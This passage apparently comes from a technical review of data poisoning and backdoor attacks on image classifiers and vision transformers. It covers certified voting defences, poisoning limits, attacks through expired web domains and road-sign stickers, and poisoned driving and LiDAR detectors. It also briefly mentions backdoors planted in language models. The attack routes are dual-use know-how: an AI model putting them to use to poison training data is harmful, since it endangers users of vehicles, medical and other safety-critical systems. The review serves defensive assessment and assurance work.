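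Results from Levine and Feizi's second method suggest how much shared weights might help. The method assumes that the attacker can change labels but not images, so all the models can share features learned from all the unlabelled images. With 250 groups on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 55.65% to 90.33%, and predictions for half of the test images were guaranteed against 124 changed labels, one short of the maximum. This guarantee doesn't cover altered images, but a frozen transformer pretrained on trusted images could similarly supply shared features when the attacker alters the fine-tuning images.

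The patch certificate needs a separate model for each group of patches, because attention mixes all the patches and a defender therefore can't get separate votes from the tokens of a single model. Each transformer needs less computation if it leaves out the missing tokens, whereas Hammoudeh and Lowd's CNNs processed full-size images with the missing pixels set to zero. With seven patch tokens and a class token, an attention matrix has 64 entries, compared with 38,809 for the full image. It is unclear whether a transformer can recognise much from seven of 196 patches. Doan and colleagues' models coped with losing almost half of the image, but here 96% would be missing.

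Common training techniques can also break the separation. If the defender shifts or crops an image before removing the other groups' patches, altered pixels can move into a position that belongs to another model. Mixup breaks the separation needed for the image certificate if it blends images from different groups, so a defender would have to blend only within each group. The constants that rescale pixel values can also carry information between groups if they are calculated from the whole training set. Levine and Feizi found this problem in the code they built on and recalculated the constants for each group.

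Finally, the same data must always produce the same model. Levine and Feizi sort the images and fix the random seeds to ensure this. Anyone fine-tuning a transformer would have to do the same.

### How much poison could any defence tolerate?

The small certificates on CIFAR-10 could mean that voting is a poor defence or that the task is hard to protect. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, argue for the second explanation. Their conjecture is that if the best possible learning method needs at least n₀ clean examples to classify an input reliably, then no defence can tolerate more than about

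N / n₀

poisoned examples in a training set of N. "About" hides a constant factor that the conjecture leaves open. The attacker may insert and delete examples and knows how the clean data are distributed.

A learner that needs at least n₀ examples can draw that many at random from the N in the training set. If m of the N examples are poisoned, the sample contains m × n₀/N poisoned ones on average. Once m reaches N/n₀, this average is at least one, and the learner can no longer count on a clean sample large enough to learn from.

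Wang and colleagues proved the relation only in three idealised settings. In one, every input has an unrelated label and the learner has to memorise them all. In another, each class forms a round cloud of points, and the closer a test point is to the boundary between two classes, the more clean examples the learner needs and the less poison it can tolerate. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often on images that clean models tend to misclassify.

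The third setting is the closest to fine-tuning. It assumes a perfect feature extractor that sorts images into the right clusters, so the learner only has to match each cluster to its label. The number of clean examples it needs is then proportional to the number of classes, and the number of poisoned examples it can tolerate is proportional to N divided by the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, N divided by the number of classes is 5,000, the size of one class. This is a plausible upper limit, since an attacker who can replace every example of a class can give that class another label.

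Real pretrained models fall between this ideal and training from scratch. If a CNN needs 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to become useful, the limit under the conjecture is around 50 poisoned images. If a pretrained transformer needs only 100, the limit rises to around 500, which is Peery's main budget. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but they suggest that good pretraining could make fine-tuning much easier to defend, provided the pretraining data are clean.

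Deep Partition Aggregation comes close to the conjectured limit. Splitting N training images into groups of n₀ gives N/n₀ groups, and if the winning class leads by a share s of the votes, the certificate is about s × N/(2n₀). Models that learn from less data should therefore give better certificates. Wang and colleagues tested this with stronger augmentation. On CIFAR-10, models then reached the same accuracy with half as many images, so the researchers could double the number of groups. The certificates roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs.

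The conjecture limits how many poisoned samples the best defence can tolerate, and ordinary training can fail with far fewer. If models trained on separate groups of fixed size vote on each prediction, a larger dataset would mean more groups and a larger certificate. The near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant backdoors in language models may therefore reflect a weakness of training one model on all the data, rather than a general property of poisoned data.

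### When a stronger trigger weakens a backdoor

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied how strong an attacker should make a trigger in the training images when its strength at test time is fixed, for example by the size of a sticker. They analysed linear classifiers with two classes of bell-shaped data. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share φ of the training examples from one class and changes their labels.

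For classifiers trained with squared error, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger is approximately

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C don't depend on α. The formula assumes that the trigger has nothing in common with the difference between the classes. At first, h grows with α. For large α it shrinks again, and it is highest at α = √(B/C).

A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to fit. The classifier needs only a small weight on the trigger to get them right, and that weight is too small to change the prediction when the test trigger is weaker. A stronger training trigger also makes the poisoned examples interfere less with the clean ones, so clean accuracy rises.

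When the share of poisoned examples, φ, is small, A and C are both roughly proportional to it. The highest value of h, A/(2√(BC)), therefore grows with the square root of φ, while the best trigger strength for training is proportional to 1/√φ. If φ drops from 4% to 1%, the best strength roughly doubles and the weight on the trigger roughly halves. Flynn and colleagues also proved that, in this setting, the most damaging trigger lies along the direction in which clean data vary least.

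They found the same peak in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the data poisoned and a 2-by-2-pixel trigger in the corner. They didn't test transformers, but the result agrees in part with BadViT, where a model trained on a stronger pattern almost never responded to a fainter one at test time. A transformer's attention weights change with the trigger, so the formula for linear classifiers can't predict where its peak would be.

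An experiment that always uses the strongest training trigger its limit ε allows may therefore underestimate the attack.

### Solving for the worst attack

A voting certificate assumes that every poisoned group votes exactly as the attacker wants. This can be too cautious, so a prediction without a certificate may still be safe. In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues presented a method that aims for an exact answer by treating the attacker's changes, the training run and the final prediction as one optimisation problem. They solve it with mixed-integer programming, which handles problems where some variables must be whole numbers, such as a 0 or 1 for whether each image is altered. The solution is either an attack that works or a proof that none exists within the limits. Unlike the voting methods, this method can take account of a small ε.

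This precision makes the problem large, because it must represent the model's weights after every training step, since each step depends on the one before. DeiT-Ti has about 5 million weights, and one pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images takes 391 steps, so a single pass involves nearly 2 billion weight values. Peery trained for 40 passes. Exact certification is therefore feasible only for very small networks and short training runs.

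Attention is also difficult for solvers of this kind, which work best on networks built from additions, multiplications and simple on-off rules. Attention uses the softmax function, which contains exponentials. A solver would have to approximate these, and its answer would no longer be exact unless the proof accounted for the error. The guarantee also covers only the single training run that the defender fixes in advance.

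## What follows for vehicles, medical imaging and other safety-critical systems?

Whether the limit on patches or the limit on images matters more for a safety-critical system depends on how an attacker can reach its training data. An attacker who poisons data through the web usually controls whole images but only a tiny share of the dataset. Someone who puts stickers on road signs controls only a small area of each image, but the stickers may appear in thousands of images. In the driving experiments described below, researchers poisoned models other than vision transformers and inserted every trigger with software.

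### Who can alter what

According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), the non-profit LAION built its LAION-5B dataset from image links and alternative text, the descriptions that website authors attach to their pictures. Anyone who publishes pictures before a crawl for such a dataset can therefore write the captions and alter every patch. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that LAION also used a model to score how well each picture matched its text. That check might have removed a plainly false caption, but someone who buys an expired web domain can swap the pictures afterwards.

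A sticker on a road sign appears in the recordings of every camera car that passes. The attacker who put it there doesn't control the labels, and an honest annotator will label the sign correctly, but the sticker may still be enough for a clean-label backdoor. If it appears only on 80 km/h signs, a model could learn to associate it with that class, and the attacker could later put the same sticker on a stop sign. Because the sticker falls in different patches in different photographs, it would soon exceed a certificate's limit on the total number of altered positions.

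A hospital that contributes scans to a shared training set controls every patch of those scans and often the diagnoses that serve as labels. If it later sends its patients' scans to the finished model, it also controls some test inputs and so has everything a backdoor requires. A rare disease may have only a few hundred training scans, so one hospital could supply a large share of them.

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a policy paper from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, adds insiders, annotation pipelines and public model collections to the possible routes of attack. An attack by a supplier of pretrained weights falls outside data poisoning, because limits on images or patches don't restrict what the supplier can put into the weights.

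| Attacker | Training images | Patches per image | Labels | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of pictures before a crawl | Own pictures | All | Writes the captions | Needs separate access |
| Buyer of an expired domain | Pictures at the bought addresses | All | Can only make them false by swapping pictures | Needs separate access |
| Person who marks road signs | As many as cameras record | A few, in varying places | None | Yes, by marking another sign |
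| Hospital contributing scans | Its own contribution | All | Often | Yes, if it also uses the model |
| Dishonest annotator | None | None | Those assigned to the annotator | Needs separate access |

### How much damage can web images do?

Carlini and colleagues simulated the domain buyer's attack on a CLIP-type vision transformer, which learns to match pictures with captions and can then classify a picture by comparing it with the names of possible classes. The model used 32-pixel patches, so a 224-pixel image had 49 of them. The team found captions in LAION-400M whose pictures an attacker could have controlled for $1,000, then replaced those pictures in a local copy of the dataset.

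With 1,000 replaced pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the attack made the model assign a chosen image to the attacker's class 60% of the time. In another test, replacing the same number of pictures made a safety filter classify a chosen image as unsuitable more than 90% of the time. The 60% figure is imprecise because it comes from one trained model and ten classes. Still, it shows that an attacker with no patch limit can succeed with a tiny share of the images, even without control over the captions. The experiment didn't include fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the error would remain after a car maker or hospital adapts the model to its own task.

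Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of the ten datasets and logged the requests to find out whether anyone still downloaded the vulnerable images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Older datasets had a larger share of links to expired domains. The share was 6.48% for PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, and 0.29% for the English part of LAION-5B.

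The face collections PubFig and FaceScrub publish fingerprints of their images, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection checked them. Strict checks can also lose a lot of data. Of 3.3 million images in a captioned dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. Most of the other images still online had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing, but a strict check would discard them all.

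The work by Carlini and colleagues doesn't support Hershkovitz's description of the manipulation of Wikipedia and LAION as real-world poisoning. Their domains returned an error message instead of a picture, and they made no edits to Wikipedia. They also searched LAION-400M for signs of earlier attacks. They found that about 183 million images had changed since release, but they found nothing malicious in a sample of several thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes.

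After researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, LAION withdrew the dataset and, on 30 August 2024, published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* reports that LAION removed 2,236 links by matching them against lists of known illegal material. This method can't find poisoned images, because they won't be on those lists.

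Many of the remaining links no longer work. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sampled pictures from the cleaned dataset and first checked that each address responded. An address that an attacker had bought would pass that check. The prices and expiry rates date from 2022 and 2023, so the attack could cost more or less today. Developers have also become reluctant to disclose their training data, which makes it hard to tell which current models would be affected.

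### Poisoning a simulated driver

In behavioural cloning, a model learns from recorded demonstrations to predict the action the demonstrator took at each camera frame. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), Kalra, Datta and colleagues poisoned such recordings in a car-racing simulation. The model was a small CNN that took 96×96-pixel frames and chose among five actions: gas, brake, left, right or nothing.

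The attacker put a red square in the top left corner of some "gas" frames and left the labels unchanged. With a 3-by-3-pixel square in 5% of the gas frames (2.31% of all frames), the poisoned model chose gas in 96.45% of the frames with the square, compared with 30.80% for an unpoisoned model. In normal driving, the poisoned model scored 838.99 on average and the unpoisoned one scored 841.28. The difference is about one standard error, so an ordinary driving test would not have revealed the backdoor.

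The harm depended on when the square appeared. Kalra and colleagues let the attacker insert it into 100 frames and compared random timing with timing based on entropy. The attacker calculated entropy from the probabilities the model gave to the five actions, rather than from attention weights as Huang and colleagues did, so low entropy means that one action has nearly all the probability. The attacker waited for frames where the entropy was below 0.005, which puts one action above 99.9%, and where that action was not gas. One example is a sharp left bend, where accelerating instead of turning takes the car off the road.

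| Trigger | Score without trigger | 100 random frames | 100 chosen frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 832.74 | 794.96 | −4,731.69 |
| Square of random noise | 858.38 | 841.96 | 577.43 |

The standard error of the lowest score was almost 1,200 points, so the damage varied widely between runs. The paper's conclusion describes the chosen frames as moments of high uncertainty, but the method selects moments of low uncertainty.

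Kalra and colleagues also varied the size of the square from a single pixel to the whole frame. With 5% of gas frames poisoned, the effect levelled off at about 5 by 5 pixels, or 0.3% of the frame. They suspect that the share of poisoned frames matters more than the size of the trigger. The noise square is better evidence for this than the red square, which already worked almost every time with few pixels and few frames. At 3 by 3 pixels and with 5% of gas frames poisoned, the noise square worked 80.35% of the time. Enlarging it helped only slightly, while poisoning 20% to 25% of the gas frames raised its success rate to nearly 100%.

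For this backdoor, poisoning more images helped the attacker more than altering a larger area of each image. Peery found the opposite for a targeted attack on a vision transformer, but that attack used no trigger.

### Poisoning a detector with cameras and LiDAR

Many driving systems combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) planted backdoors in three detectors that use both sensors to draw three-dimensional boxes around cars. None of the detectors was a vision transformer.

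Combining camera and LiDAR data can protect against ordinary camera triggers. LiDAR returns scattered points, and these detectors attach camera information to those points. Two of the three therefore discard most of a trigger's pixels and keep different ones in each frame. Three existing attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time on one of these two, Focals Conv-F. BadFusion overcomes this protection with a square of nearly uniform colour, placed where the LiDAR points on a car are densest. At test time, the attacker can predict that place from the camera image alone.

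Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned 15% of the training data from KITTI, a dataset of recorded street scenes with 3,712 training frames. That is about 557 frames if the share refers to frames. They added a 15-by-15-pixel trigger and changed the labels so that the boxes around cars became smaller. With the trigger present, the box shrank in 95.28%, 90.54% and 92.44% of cases on the three detectors tested. When they instead moved the boxes in the training labels, cars with the trigger disappeared from one detector's output about 90% to 95% of the time. The tests covered only clearly visible cars that a clean detector found accurately, and the box-shrinking attack counted as a success however little the box shrank.

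The study also varied the share of poisoned training data and the trigger size together, which the backdoor studies on vision transformers did not do. The table shows how often the bounding boxes shrank on one detector, MVX-Net.

| Trigger size | 15% of training data poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 pixels | 95.28% | 91.52% |
| 20 × 20 pixels | 62.44% | 84.03% |

The larger trigger did worse at both poisoning rates. Chaturvedi and colleagues think that a larger trigger looks less consistent after the detector combines data from the two sensors. Chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the gap. The table shows that an attacker may have no use for the extra area, which is consistent with the rule that a looser limit can't weaken the best attack.

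Chaturvedi and colleagues describe an attacker who puts a sticker on a car before driving. The sticker would provide the trigger at test time, but the attack also needs false boxes in the training frames, so the attacker would have to supply labelled data or corrupt the annotation. The study also kept the trigger's size fixed, whereas a real sticker looks smaller from farther away. If it is 15 pixels wide at 10 metres, it is 5 pixels wide at 30 metres.

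### Altered inputs are not evidence of poisoning

Much of the best-known evidence about vision failures in dangerous settings concerns evasion. Vassilev and colleagues mention cars that swerved into oncoming lanes, stop signs that a model misclassified as speed limit signs, and people in glasses whom a high-security system misidentified. They attribute all three to altered input images.

The same caution applies to lane detection. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on machines that act in the physical world, classifies lane detection as a form of object detection. It lists DRP (2021) as a physical attack, which uses a patch on the road surface to mislead a lane-keeping system. DRP doesn't change the training data, so it doesn't show how many poisoned road images a lane detector would tolerate.

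*Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on transformers with border security in mind. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 16-pixel patches to tell pictures of people from other pictures, then added a computed pattern with simulated fabric creases to the images. The models missed between 40.04% and 99.97% of the people. The pattern covered 30% to 60% of the image, so some of the effect may have come from hiding the person. The attacker needed no access to the training data.

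Poisoning of vision transformers matters for vehicles and robots mainly because developers use the same pretrained transformers as the visual part of many different systems. Li and colleagues point out that a weakness can therefore spread to all of them. The possible consequences they list for backdoors range from misperception to malicious plans and loss of control. The CLIP experiment by Carlini and colleagues makes it plausible that a shared transformer could be poisoned, since it poisoned a transformer of a kind that others reuse. The driving experiments show harm in driving systems, but they used different models, so together these experiments don't demonstrate the whole path from a poisoned shared transformer to harm in a vehicle.

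| Study | Task | Vision transformer? | Poisoned training data? | Physical test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Matching pictures with captions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalra and colleagues | Simulated racing | No, a CNN | Yes | No |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Detecting cars in street scenes | No | Yes | No, triggers inserted by software |
| Cools and colleagues | Recognising people | Yes | No | No, simulated creases |

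The medical case in Hershkovitz's paper is further from vision. It is a 2018 study of poisoned data on warfarin, a blood thinner, in which a model predicted a number. The study supports the concern that small changes to clinical data can mislead a model, but it doesn't show how many scans or patches an attacker would have to alter to mislead an image classifier.

### Why average accuracy misses the attack

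Suppose a face recognition system is 95% accurate on 10,000 test photographs. If poisoning changes the result for one of them, accuracy moves by 0.01 percentage points. The standard error of the measurement is about 0.2 points, twenty times larger. The effect is even harder to see because the intruder's photograph is unlikely to be in the test set.

A backdoor escapes the measurement for another reason. Let A be the accuracy on clean inputs, q the share of inputs in use that carry the trigger, and s the attack's success rate on those inputs. If the attack is equally likely to succeed whether or not the model would otherwise have been right, the accuracy in use is approximately

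A(1 − qs)

On a clean test set, q is 0, so the result is A whether the backdoor always works or never does. Adding more clean images only makes the estimate of A more precise.

A drop in clean accuracy can occasionally reveal an attack. In BadFusion, the standard accuracy score of MVX-Net fell from 93.75% to 88.65%, which a careful developer would notice. But the scores of the other two detectors rose slightly, so a normal score is no evidence that the data are clean.

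A more informative test is to train the model again without one supplier's images and compare the two models on the inputs that matter most. The developer would need to repeat this for each supplier, and would still miss a backdoor unless some of those inputs contained the trigger.

### What NIST and the EU ask for

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, it separately lists targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning and clean-label backdoors, all of which violate a model's integrity. It also lists clean-label poisoning under attacks on availability. Corrupt pretrained weights belong under model poisoning, which the taxonomy also lists as a supply-chain attack.

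The document gives developers, suppliers and auditors a shared vocabulary, but it has no legal force. It describes its guidance as voluntary and does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. A company can therefore follow its terms exactly without committing to withstand any particular number of altered images.

The EU's AI Act is binding, and once its rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 will require providers to make those systems resilient to outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers will also have to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pretrained components (model poisoning). The article sets no limit in images, patches or pixel values. It also doesn't apply directly to cars, which EU vehicle-approval law covers, although the Commission must take the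 Act's requirements into account when making certain rules under that law.

### What an assurance case should state

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Neither NIST nor the AI Act specifies a poisoning budget, so the developer has to set one and explain its basis in the assurance case.

Consider a classifier trained on 50,000 chest scans from five hospitals, each of which contributed 10,000. Only 300 scans show a certain rare tumour, and one hospital supplied 120 of them. The assurance case should then include these points:

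- The image budget for one dishonest hospital is 10,000 scans, or 20% of the training set. For the rare tumour, it is 120 correctly labelled scans, or 40% of the class.
- There is no patch limit, because the hospital supplies the whole file. There is no firm pixel limit either, unless someone else inspects the scans.
- The hospital controls its labels, except where an independent doctor reads the same scans.
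- The hospital has access to test inputs if it later sends its own patients' scans to the model.

With these answers, the developer can't rely on evidence that patch limits weaken an attack. Evidence about backdoors with false labels is more relevant, such as the BadNets attack, which usually succeeded against a vision transformer by poisoning 600 ImageNet images. Ordinary filtering and augmentation may help, but a voting certificate for ten or twenty altered images would cover far too few. If the developer trained a separate model on each hospital's scans and let the five models vote, one dishonest hospital could change only one vote, so it couldn't overturn a prediction that had at least four. However, each model would learn from far fewer scans.

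An attacker targeting a traffic-sign classifier is limited mainly by the size of a sticker and the number of photographs that show it. A sticker 32 pixels wide touches about nine 16-pixel patches on average, less than 5% of the patches in a 224-pixel image. The attacker can use any colour and put an identical sticker on another sign later, but doesn't control the labels. The developer can reduce the number of images the attacker can poison by keeping only a fixed number of photographs of each physical sign, however many cars pass it.

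Pretrained weights need a separate entry that records who trained them, on which data, and how the developer verified the downloaded file. A matching file fingerprint can't show that the supplier's training data were clean.

Hershkovitz recommends checking the origin and integrity of data when a dataset or model is first made, rather than waiting until deployment, and planning on the assumption that some poisoning will occur. For a system that keeps learning, the developer also has to recalculate the budget before each round of training, because a sticker that stays on a road sign can appear in more images every month.
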